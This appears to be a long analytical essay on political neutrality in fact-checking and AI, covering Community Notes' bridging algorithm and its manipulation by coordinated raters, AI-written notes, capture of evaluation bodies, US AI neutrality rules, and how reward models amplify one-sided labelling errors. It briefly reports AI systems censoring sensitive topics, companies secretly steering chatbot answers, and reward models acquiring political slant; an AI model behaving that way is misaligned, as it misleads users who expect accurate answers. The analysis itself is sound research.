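Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, measured behaviour instead of stated trust. She recruited 1,450 Republicans to use a simulated social media feed, with posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Fact-checking labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. Community notes reduced it more than independent fact-checkers did in her main analysis, but the difference disappeared in some of her checks. Labels attributed to AI had the most reliable effect. Few Americans say they trust chatbots, so this result is surprising, and it suggests that polls may understate how willing Republicans are to act on an AI system's verdict. But the effects are small, and people may repost less without changing their minds.

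### Notes that never appear

Most notes never reach the public. Truong and colleagues report that 8.3% of notes written up to January 2025 achieved "helpful" status, after an average delay of 26 hours. The monthly share fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. They also cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note never displayed one.

Because of the delay, notes do much less than they could. Miller and colleagues cite research by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached. But most people who will ever see a post have usually seen it by the next day.

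Notes can remain undecided because too few people rate them, as well as because raters disagree politically. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a decision had fewer than ten ratings, so they had little chance of appearing even if everybody who saw them approved.

Paid panels would avoid that shortage of ratings, but they would not help with claims on which the two sides really disagree. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that bridging needs at least a few people from each side to agree, and that in an extreme case it might work only on trivial subjects, though they had seen it select good notes on contentious political and health topics. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that notes that had already appeared were more likely to disappear again if they concerned high-stakes topics. A correction could therefore disappear within a day even though the evidence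 had not changed.

Nobody can count exactly how many helpful notes the algorithm hides, because there is no agreed list of helpful notes. Truong and colleagues therefore ran the algorithm's real code on simulated notes whose helpfulness they had set. When every simulated rater rated every note, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as on X, it hid more than 40% of them, even though all the raters were honest. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those displayed were unhelpful.

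These figures depend on a sharp cut-off. A simulated note with a true helpfulness of 0.41 and an estimated score of 0.39 counts as a good note wrongly hidden, although the estimate is off by only 0.02. The difference between 1.3% and 40% is more informative than either figure because it shows how much the method depends on having plenty of ratings.

Sabotage had a larger effect. When about 12% of the simulated raters consistently marked down notes they considered helpful, the algorithm stopped displaying any helpful notes. The filter for bad raters failed at about the same point, because it compares each rater with the consensus, which the saboteurs had shifted.

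Recruiting 12% of all contributors would be difficult, but hiding a single note takes far fewer people. In the earlier example, the second correction would disappear if five of the 20 right-leaning raters, or 17 of the 80 left-leaning raters, changed their ratings from helpful to not helpful. Bridging gives both groups equal influence, so each member of the smaller group has more influence, and a campaign can achieve more by organising that group.

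Some people have tried to remove notes by organising raters. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B shots. A note refuting it became visible after about three hours. The account behind the post, Shadow of Ezra, then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note stopped being shown. Other raters might have brought it down anyway. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty more such appeals from this channel and another.

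### AI-written notes and Meta's version

AI systems now write many of the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them, and X adopted this arrangement in September 2025. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have since helped raise the number of notes displayed each day by 86%. X's own program, Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. It finds posts through users' requests, including their questions to X's chatbot Grok. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people.

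Li and Bakker, who had both earlier written about AI notes with members of X's team, tested a separate AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using about 108,000 ratings. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average, but the improvement was very uneven, as these estimates from one version of their statistical model show.

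| Raters | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The AI notes were more popular overall, but the gap between left and right ratings grew from about 0.03 to 0.11. A bridging algorithm would still favour them, because a higher rating from one side raises a note's score as long as the other side's rating doesn't fall much.

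Thirteen percent of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes.

In explaining their ratings, raters were more likely to praise the AI notes than the human notes for good sources (58% against 51%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). However, in unfavourable or mixed ratings, they marked AI notes as incorrect 24% of the time and human notes 23% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Raters seem to have preferred the AI notes' sourcing and tone without finding them more accurate. They also called the AI notes unnecessary more often, in many cases because the AI had tried to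 correct a joke.

Language models can help write notes in other ways. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature X introduced in February 2026, in which Grok drafts notes and revises them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reviews research on "Supernotes". A language model combines existing notes into several new versions, and a simulated jury of diverse raters picks the best. Contributors found these more helpful than the best human notes. The same review covers an experiment in which pairs of people wrote more helpful notes than individuals, and politically mixed pairs did better on Republican-leaning posts. Involving the other side in writing a note might prevent some objections that bridging detects only after people rate it.

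X's submission limits give developers of AI writers a reason to avoid claims that divide the parties. An AI writer can submit 50 notes a day if 10% of its notes succeed, and 500 if 20% do. Community Writer therefore skips posts that seem unlikely to end up with a displayed note, and it withdraws notes after as few as three discouraging ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it means bridging could affect which claims get checked as well as which corrections appear. Researchers could test this by comparing how often Community Writer skips false claims that both parties recognise as false with how often it skips those that only one party does.

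Meta uses the same core algorithm in its own version, which began in the United States in 2025. Truong and colleagues report that by that summer about 70,000 people had written around 15,000 notes, of which only about 6% appeared publicly. Meta's *Community Notes* describes tests in 16 Latin American countries, where the company plans to move away from professional fact-checkers once it is satisfied with the results. Unlike X, Meta had not given outside researchers access to its data or algorithm when Truong and colleagues wrote, so a sceptic could not check whether the hidden notes mostly corrected one party.

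### Maximum equal approval

Community Notes can leave a post without a note when the two sides disagree, but a chatbot has to say something when a user asks about a disputed subject. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes handling this situation with a rule he calls maximum equal approval.

He first rejects two simpler rules. One would forbid an AI system from changing anyone's political opinions. Developers could train for this by measuring how people intend to vote before and after a conversation. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and such a system would have to hide those reasons or lie about them. The other rule would require only that every statement be true. A system could satisfy it and still mislead people by choosing true facts that favour one side.

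Stray would instead show an answer to people on each side of the question and ask whether it fairly represents their view alongside other views. They can approve an answer without agreeing with it or preferring it. Suppose one answer gets approval from 80% of one side and 20% of the other, a second from 55% of each side, and a third from 30% of each. The system should give the second answer.

He states the rule in two ways that can conflict. Strict equality would rank an answer approved by 55% of each side above one approved by 60% of one side and 58% of the other, even though the second has more approval on both sides. His other wording avoids this by choosing the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which means comparing answers by their lower figure. Read this way, maximum equal approval is considerably stricter than bridging. The table applies three rules to the two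 corrections from the start of this section and to a third that everyone on the left and a quarter of the right approve.

| Approval from left and right | Average of all 100 raters | Bridging score (0.40 needed) | Lower side's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 10% | 78% | 0.325 | 10% |
| 70% and 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 70% |
| 100% and 25% | 85% | 0.425 | 25% |

Under the same simplified calculation, bridging would display the last correction even though three quarters of the right reject it. The penalties might keep it below the threshold, but the formula does not require a majority on each side. A designer who wants broad trust could add that requirement.

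Community Notes estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, whereas Stray would identify the main positions on each question, perhaps three to five. Somebody must then decide which positions are common or consequential enough to include. Stray thinks an AI system needn't mention the flat-earth theory whenever the shape of the Earth comes up, but should present the best arguments for it to a user who believes it, in the hope that the user finds the arguments for a round Earth more convincing. He warns that people could get a fringe view included by making it look more popular than it is.

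To illustrate, Stray had a small language model answer whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. Of its three answers, one leaned towards no, one leaned towards yes, and the third set out arguments on both sides. He expects the third to do best but did not survey anyone. He acknowledges that even the best answer might win only 20% approval from each side, because partisans often see balanced coverage as hostile. Surveying people about every answer would be impractical, so he suggests training a model to predict what each side would say.

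This is a sensible standard for presenting a dispute, but it does not tell a user who is right. Suppose someone asks whether crime fell last year, and good evidence shows that it did. A plain "yes" might get approval from 90% of one side and 30% of the other. An answer that gave equal space to doubts about the statistics might get 60% from both and win, even if the doubts were baseless. Stray replies that if both sides value accuracy and completeness, they will not approve an answer that omits evidence or contains bad reasoning, so the winner should usually be rigorous. That is plausible for omissions that hurt one side, since its members will notice them, but less plausible for errors that neither side minds.

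### When agreement and accuracy conflict

We can't tell from the opening example which correction was accurate. The first could be correct but unwelcome to most right-leaning raters, and the second could be an error that both sides found agreeable. The approval figures would be the same, and bridging would still select the second. For instance, Americans of both parties tend to overestimate the share of the federal budget spent on foreign aid, so a note that gave too high a figure could easily win approval from both.

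The high accuracy of Community Notes on COVID-19 vaccines is somewhat reassuring, but that subject has plenty of authoritative sources. The accuracy figure also doesn't count accurate notes that one side kept hidden.

Agreement between political opponents can be evidence of accuracy, because each side has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Suppose a typical rater approves 50% of accurate notes and 10% of inaccurate ones when they dislike the message, and 80% and 60% when they like it. Someone who initially gives a note a 50% chance of being accurate should raise that estimate to 83% if a rater who dislikes its message approves it, but only to 57% if the rater likes the message. If a rater who dislikes the message rejects the note, the estimate should fall only to 36%, because such raters often reject accurate notes too.

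On these invented but reasonable figures, approval across party lines is good evidence that a note is accurate, but a lack of it is only weak evidence that the note is wrong. This supports using bridging to decide which notes to display, but not treating a low bridging score as a verdict of "false". The argument holds only if the two sides make different mistakes, so it fails on subjects where they make the same one, such as foreign aid.

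Wojcik and colleagues designed the system to avoid displaying bad notes, even if that meant hiding good ones. That choice is defensible for a social media company, since a hidden note leaves the post as it was. It is less suitable for a factual-accuracy procedure, which has to give every statement a score.

A procedure could avoid most of the conflict by using bridging only after a separate accuracy check. A jury or expert panel would first decide which of several explanations of a verdict were accurate. Raters from both parties would then choose the fairest of those, and the public would see that one. This could remove needless provocation, such as sarcasm or a source that one side despises. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* reports a benefit of this kind from citing unbiased sources.

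Some accurate verdicts would still be unpopular with one side however they were worded. The procedure should publish these anyway, because otherwise either party could suppress a true statement by refusing to approve it. It should also report each side's approval next to the accuracy score. For example, a reader might see that a claim scored 0.9 for accuracy and that 85% of left-leaning and 30% of right-leaning raters accepted the verdict. This loses some of the appeal of bridging, since Republicans would sometimes see verdicts that most Republicans had rejected, and the accuracy check would depend on judges they might not trust.

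Researchers could measure how often the choice arises by drawing a random sample of the notes that X has never displayed, having juries judge their accuracy without seeing the ratings, and counting how many of the accurate ones correct each party's politicians. If far more of them corrected one party's politicians, even after allowing for how many notes people had written about each party, the algorithm would have a slant that nobody could detect from the displayed notes alone.

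## Protecting the procedure from political capture and from its own errors

A procedure that publishes accurate but unpopular verdicts gives the losing side a reason to take control of it. A patient party could get most of what it wanted through lawful appointments, without bribing anyone or ordering anyone to lie, and the people judging claims might sincerely believe that nothing had changed.

### How a sound procedure goes bad

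A board of nine might choose the experts for hard cases by majority vote, with four members who lean left, four who lean right, and a ninth who is difficult to place. When the ninth retires, the governing party could replace her with a respected economist who shares its outlook. Critics would have little to object to because he is well qualified.

The next hard case is the claim that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment. Two kinds of study give conflicting answers, and the new majority picks experts who mostly prefer one kind. These experts give the claim 6 out of 10, where the old board's experts would have given it 4. Either score is defensible. The following year, panels judging claims about particular states cite that verdict instead of rereading the studies. A developer then trains an AI judge on several thousand verdicts, and the AI picks up the preference for one kind of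 study, although nobody wrote it down as a rule. Once the AI also screens appeals, it applies the same preference to challenges against slanted verdicts. The other party may later win an election and replace the board, but the precedents and the AI judge will still be in use.

A simple formula shows how much the reliance on earlier verdicts matters:

next slant = r × current slant + a

The current appointees add some slant, a, in each round of verdicts, and a fraction, r, of the existing slant carries over through precedents and trained software. If a and r stay constant, the total slant settles at a ÷ (1 − r). Appointees who add 2 points on a 100-point scale eventually produce a slant of 4 points if r is 0.5, and 20 points if r is 0.9. If neutral appointees then take over, the slant halves in one round if r is 0.5, but in about seven rounds if r is 0.9.

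Honest mistakes persist in the same way. With r at 0.9, a single 10-point error would still distort verdicts by about 3.5 points ten rounds later. Evans and colleagues call this danger ossification. Panels could avoid it by ignoring precedent, but they would then have to review the same evidence repeatedly and would sometimes score similar claims differently. A compromise would bind panels to earlier decisions about what words mean but require them to judge the evidence afresh.

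### Reasons, appeals and second looks

Publishing the reasons for each verdict lets outsiders look for slant. In the minimum wage case, a critic could see that the panel had relied on one kind of study. The main drawback is that a careful explanation may take longer to write than the verdict took to reach. Reasons can also hide a slant, because a skilled panel can justify almost any choice among conflicting studies. They are more useful if the panel has to list the evidence it set aside and show how counting it would change the score. Naming the judges would help critics spot a pattern in appointments, but it would expose the judges to threats. The board could publish how it selected them and release their names a few years later.

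Appeals correct only the errors that somebody challenges. Suppose a procedure makes 100 wrong verdicts, of which 50 hurt each party. Party A has a well-funded legal team and appeals against 80% of the verdicts that wrongly hurt it, while Party B appeals against 20%. Even if the appeal panel never makes a mistake, 10 errors against Party A and 40 against Party B will remain. The appeals have halved the number of errors, but a procedure that was unbiased now strongly favors Party A. An independent office could offset this by appealing on behalf of whichever side has challenged fewer verdicts. The two panels also need to be appointed by different bodies, or a party that controls the appointing body will control both panels.

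Evaluators could also treat every verdict as provisional and reopen it when new evidence appears. Each verdict could state what findings would reopen it. This would take less work than giving every verdict an expiry date, which would create a growing workload. A body that judges 2,000 new claims a year and re-examines every verdict after two years would have 4,000 cases in its third year and 6,000 in its fifth. If reopening depends on new findings, though, a captured board could be quick to notice those that help its own side.

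A random check would be harder to manipulate. Each year, outsiders could draw 100 old verdicts at random and give them to new panels that don't know the original results. Suppose the new panels change 15 verdicts, and 12 of the changes favour the same party. If changes were equally likely to favour either party, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 4% of the time. Such a split would justify an investigation, though the new panels could be the biased ones.

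### One body or several

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that having several evaluation bodies makes it more likely that some group will capture at least one of them. How serious this is depends on whether people rely on any single body's verdict or on the majority's. Suppose each of five bodies has a 10% chance of capture, independent of the others. The chance that at least one is captured is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), but the chance that three or more are captured is below 1%. If there were only one body, it would have a 10% chance of capture, and no other body could contradict it.

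If an AI developer can choose which body certifies its system, one captured body is enough to do harm, because a developer with a misleading system can choose that one. A captured body can do much less harm if five bodies score each claim and the public sees the median score. Suppose four honest bodies score a claim at 0.35, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45, and a captured one scores it at 0.95. The average is 0.51, which would pass a threshold of 0.5, but the median is 0.42.

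This protection also depends on the bodies being independent. If there is a 5% chance that one government or funder captures all of them at once, the chance that most of them are captured is at least 5%, however many bodies there are. Running five bodies also costs more, and partisans may follow whichever one they like, as Kokotajlo feared.

Decentralised bodies have no board to take over. Evans and colleagues think that systems like Wikipedia may be harder to capture because the participants are scattered and hard to identify. But this anonymity also makes it hard to see who has organised them, and on Community Notes a small organised group can hide a note. The volunteers also usually depend on a central owner who can change the scoring formula or close the site.

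A government can even run its own crowdsourced fact-checking. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, describes Coronafake, a Russian state-sponsored project that asked people to collect news reports contradicting official accounts of the pandemic, including casualty figures. Another state-backed site, Lapsha.Media, lets users share analyses of what they think are fakes. Outsiders can't easily tell how many people really take part in such projects. Asmolov argues that the projects matter less for their size than for recruiting citizens to monitor dissent.

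### A right to dissent

If all these protections fail, people can still benefit from hearing the opposing view. Panels could publish the minority's reasons with the verdict, and AI systems could state the dissenting view with a caveat, as Evans and colleagues recommend. In the sixteenth-century example, an AI system could say that nearly all physicians recommend leeches for a fever, but that patients treated without them seem to recover just as often.

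Letting systems give dissenting answers with a caveat has a drawback in ordinary times, because some false theories will circulate with a caveat that readers skip. It also fails if a captured board controls the caveat, since the board could demand a warning so long or insulting that nobody would take the dissenting view seriously. Fixed wording, such as "the panel rejected this view by seven votes to two", would leave less room for abuse. Developers would also need a guarantee that dissenting answers wouldn't count against their systems, because most companies would otherwise avoid giving them.

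### Meta's fact-checkers and the Bureau of Labor Statistics

Meta's fact-checking programme had several of these safeguards. From 2016, the company paid many organisations to rate posts on its platforms. They published their reasons, and people could dispute the ratings their posts received. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and replace it with its own version of Community Notes. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that fact-checkers' biases affected what they chose to check, and that the programme had too often become a tool for censorship. Fact-checkers replied that they had never removed a post and that Meta decided what to do with their ratings.

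Kaplan's point about choosing claims is reasonable in principle, and many Republicans' low opinion of fact-checkers gave Meta a reason to try something else. But Meta announced the change two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, and when a reporter asked him whether the company was responding to his threats against it, he answered "probably". His answer doesn't establish Meta's motive. Whatever the motive was, a single company could end the arrangement because the fact-checkers all depended on it for money and for access to its users. Several funders with contracts ending in different years would have given them more protection. But guaranteed funding also protects a bad fact-checker from justified criticism.

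Revising provisional verdicts can expose a procedure to political attack. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official American employment figures, publishes a first estimate each month and revises it as more employers reply to its survey. On 1 August 2025, it lowered its estimate of combined job growth in May and June from 291,000 to 33,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged.

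The administration's supporters argued that such large revisions needed an explanation and that new leadership could restore confidence. They had a point about quality, since fewer employers now answer the survey. Their case grew stronger in September, when the bureau's preliminary annual revision cut estimated job growth by 911,000 for the year to March 2025, most of which Joe Biden was president for. However, the bureau had published a similar preliminary cut of 818,000 in August 2024, less than three months before an election in which Biden's vice-president was the Democratic candidate, so it is unlikely that the bureau was trying to help the Democrats.

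Critics, including William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, also pointed out that the staff complete the estimates before the commissioner sees them. That separation is a good safeguard against a biased commissioner, but it did not protect McEntarfer from blame for the result, and the revisions became the evidence against her. A factual-accuracy procedure that corrects itself would face the same risk, which it could reduce by publishing an expected range with each verdict. If people know in advance that one verdict in twenty usually changes, a change is less likely to look like an admission of fraud.

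Trump first chose the conservative economist E. J. Antoni as successor, but economists on the left and right criticized the choice, and the White House withdrew the nomination in September 2025. So the need for Senate approval seems to have provided some protection. But future commissioners now know they can be fired for publishing an unwelcome number.

### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as purchasing rules

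The American government has also begun to set standards for accurate and neutral AI. President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars it from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

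The administration argues in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) that such ideologies bias AI systems and make them less accurate. The order's best example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. People in either party can check what the Founding Fathers looked like, so this is a fair complaint about accuracy.

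The order is less even-handed when it counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem. Researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports some of these concepts, and an accurate answer might have to explain them. An order that names only one side's dogmas gives that side little reason to trust it.

The White House budget office put the order into practice with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply a policy on acceptable use, documents describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made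 to comply with another government's rules. Under the order, the vendor must pay for removing a system if the agency cancels the contract because the vendor failed to correct a violation.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memorandum as in force since that date. It will expire on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise. An expiry date helps guard against outdated rules, but here the office that wrote the rules also decides whether to keep them.

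In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) calls the memorandum a good starting point but objects that vendors test their own models, whereas an earlier memorandum on buying AI required independent evaluation. Complaints about biased answers go to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them. The memorandum also doesn't specify how detailed the documents must be. Hickok reports that the document for Grok 4.1, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, doesn't contain the word "bias".

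Existing contracts are another gap, because agencies need to amend them only "to the extent practicable" until they come up for extension. xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation warned the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims about "white genocide" in South Africa and its doubts about the Holocaust's death toll. As of March 2026, Hickok wrote, the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use. The coalition is not neutral, but evaluators could check the claims it cited. Even neutrally worded principles would be applied unfairly if agencies enforced them only against companies the administration dislikes.

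Neither text creates an independent judge of whether an answer is truthful, or requires agencies to publish their reasons for accepting or rejecting a model. Each agency formally makes its own decision, but most agency heads owe their jobs to the president, so these decisions are much less independent than they appear.

### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed objectives

According to the executive order, the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed going further in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026). The commission approved the proposal 2–0, according to the FTC's announcement (2026). By law, one party can hold at most three of the commission's five seats, but Trump had dismissed its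 two Democratic members in March 2025. A rule requiring political balance offers weak protection if a president can remove the other party's members.

The draft's reasoning, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets it out, runs as follows:

1. AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's aims.
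2. Customers therefore expect this.
3. A company that secretly steers answers towards another aim, such as an ideological one, may mislead them.
4. Misleading customers in a way that affects their decisions is illegal under section 5 of the FTC Act.

Ordinary mistakes caused by the technology's limits would not count, but misleading customers about how often they happen could. A company could also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, if the disclosure was prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect.

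Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when a system has objectives they wouldn't expect, though he objects to other parts of the draft. A narrow version of the policy would be fairly easy to defend. In an example from Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’*, a company promises neutrality while deliberately steering its chatbot towards liberal views. In that case, the FTC would only have to show that the company broke its promise.

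The broader version is harder to apply because the FTC would have to distinguish deliberate steering from honest mistakes. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* observes that the agency has no test for this, and AI systems already give different answers to the same question. The negligent-falsehood standard avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on motive.

In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and Electronic Frontier Foundation [EFF], 2026), three American advocacy groups argue that there is no unaltered model for the FTC to compare a steered one with, because developers rely on human judgements to make any model useful. They accept that a single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but think "accuracy" has no clear meaning for the model's behaviour as a whole. This objection is weaker against a procedure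 that scores individual statements, though anyone who combines the scores into a rating for a whole system has to defend the choice of statements.

Their main objection is constitutional. They compare the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a permanent disclaimer that the agency finds sufficient. They also note that the draft's examples of hidden aims include correcting "historical injustices" and promoting "so-called 'equity'", which identifies one side of a political argument as the problem. A later commission could use the same power against what AI systems say about climate science or vaccine safety. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

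Opposition to the draft crosses the usual political lines. *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) comes from the Washington Legal Foundation, which favours free markets. The Consumer Federation of America's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also calls for the draft to be withdrawn and accuses the agency of adopting a political agenda. Advocacy groups don't represent voters, but a standard that both kinds of group reject would start with few of the endorsements that might earn it broad trust.

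The draft could also reduce the number of competing standards, because it suggests that federal law may override state laws that push companies to alter their systems' answers. Its main example is Colorado, which had already replaced its AI law in May 2026 with a lighter one focused on disclosure (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough*, 2026). The public comment period closed on 31 July. PYMNTS reported afterwards that the FTC had not adopted a final version or said when it might.

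Even a draft can affect what companies do. Arnold & Porter warns that if the FTC adopts the draft, any perceived bias could prompt an inquiry, including into companies that adapt someone else's model. A cautious company might change its answers on disputed subjects to avoid an investigation, and the public would have no ruling to examine or appeal. An independent procedure would at least give the company published verdicts it could cite to defend an accurate answer.

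### When rival states have their own AI systems

Competition between evaluation bodies protects people only if they can consult more than one. Asmolov argues that fact-checking is becoming part of a struggle between states over who decides what counts as knowledge. In the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, each side has fact-checkers whose work lets its supporters dismiss the other side's claims. Russia's state-backed "War on Fakes" endorses claims that fit the official account and dismisses opposing ones as manipulation, and the state-sponsored Global Fact-Checking Network presents itself as an international body.

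National AI systems could make these divisions harder to overcome. Asmolov cites tests in which the Chinese model DeepSeek avoided sensitive questions about Chinese politics, while the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censored answers about the war in Ukraine and Chinese domestic politics. American models have also given distorted answers to sensitive questions in Chinese. The head of the Russian state news agency TASS has claimed that the Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this claim as a statement of intent because it doesn't show that such a system works. Russia has begun drafting a law to ban Western models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which would remove a source of contradictory answers.

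These examples come partly from journalists' experiments, and Asmolov acknowledges that the evidence is incomplete, but they show that having several AI systems is not enough. If two governments protect each other from criticism, their systems could agree on a falsehood, and a user who compared them would become more confident in it. Evaluators should therefore compare systems whose owners have opposing interests on the question being checked, and ask the question in more than one language.

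Asmolov proposes using AI less as a judge and more as a guide to the disagreement. Its answers would separate verifiable claims from disputed interpretations and from the assumptions behind each account. He insists this is not relativism, since some claims would still be false, and he presents it as an untested research programme. He expects this use of AI to be harder for authoritarian governments to exploit than a system that announces a single truth.

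That seems right for questions of interpretation, such as who bears more responsibility for a war. It offers less protection for a simple fact that a government wants to hide. A captured system could move an attack's civilian death toll from the verifiable part of the answer to the disputed part and present the official denial as one perspective among several. Readers would need an independent verdict on the death toll to know this had happened.

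## Training an AI system to follow the procedure

Even if both parties trusted a procedure and nobody had captured it, developers would still have to train an AI system to follow it. Juries and panels can judge only a tiny share of a chatbot's answers, so the system has to learn from those verdicts how to answer other questions.

The usual training pipeline has three stages:

1. People apply the procedure to several thousand of the model's answers and give each one a score.
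2. Developers train a reward model to predict those scores. They adjust it until the total of (predicted score − human score)² is as small as possible. It can then score new answers almost instantly.
3. The language model writes a very large number of answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely.

In the third stage, the model must sometimes try answers other than the one it is currently most likely to give, or it would never find better ones. This lets it improve on the human writing it first learned from. Evans and colleagues point out that a model trained only to imitate people repeats their misconceptions. For example, GPT-3, an early language model, stated that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Scoring can correct such errors if the scorers reliably mark them as false.

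During training, the language model receives only a score from the reward model, not the evidence behind the verdict. Training will therefore reinforce any behavior that raises the score, even if it has nothing to do with accuracy.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

Some of the human scores will be wrong, and the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Suppose people label 10,000 claims as accurate or inaccurate and get 500 of them (5%) wrong. Half of the claims please Party A and half please Party B, and within each half, 50% of the claims are in fact accurate.

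In one case, the errors are spread evenly, so 250 help each party. In the other, all 500 help Party A, because the scorers mark 250 inaccurate claims that please Party A as accurate and 250 accurate claims that please Party B as inaccurate. The table shows the share of each kind of claim that the scorers mark as accurate.

| Claims | 250 errors in each direction | 500 errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|
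| Accurate, pleasing Party A | 95% | 100% |
| Inaccurate, pleasing Party A | 5% | 10% |
| Accurate, pleasing Party B | 95% | 90% |
| Inaccurate, pleasing Party B | 5% | 0% |
| All claims pleasing Party A | 50% | 55% |
| All claims pleasing Party B | 50% | 45% |

When labelling errors favour neither party, they move the scores of accurate and inaccurate claims slightly closer together, but knowing which party a claim pleases doesn't help predict its label. Developers can reduce this label noise by collecting more labels or clarifying the instructions. When the errors favour Party A, knowing which party a claim pleases does help predict its label, so a reward model can make better predictions by scoring claims that please Party A about 0.1 higher than equally accurate claims that please Party B. It can do this without any concept of a party, using only each side's favourite words and sources.

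Reinforcement learning then enlarges the difference. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Take a question on which the evidence is evenly balanced, and suppose that the model starts out equally likely to give Party A's answer or Party B's. After training, the probability that it gives Party A's answer is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g/β))

where g is the gap between the two answers' rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. With even errors, g is 0 and the probability stays at 50%. With one-sided errors, the rewards are 0.55 and 0.45, so g is 0.1. If β is 0.1, the probability rises to 73%, and if β is 0.02, it rises to more than 99%. A 5% error rate has then produced a model that almost always takes Party A's side on close questions.

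In this example, accurate answers still score higher on clear questions, because an accurate answer that pleases Party B gets 0.9 and an inaccurate one that pleases Party A gets 0.1. This would not hold if all 500 errors fell on a single subject. Suppose 1,000 of the labels concern immigration, with 250 in each of the four groups. The scorers could pass every immigration claim that pleases Party A, fail every one that pleases Party B, and still be correct on 95% of the whole set. Developers therefore need to count errors by subject and by which party they favor.

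Adding more AI judges, like adding more human scorers, doesn't remove the errors they share. Evans and colleagues hoped that supervisors built by different developers would have different biases, which would mostly cancel out. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well juries of three AI models could judge whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge (89.55%), because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

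### Political slant without political labels

A reward model can also acquire a political slant even when nobody has mislabelled a political claim. In 2024, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on four collections of true and false statements, covering science, everyday facts, Wikipedia entries and difficult general questions. Very little of this material was political, and they removed what they found. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

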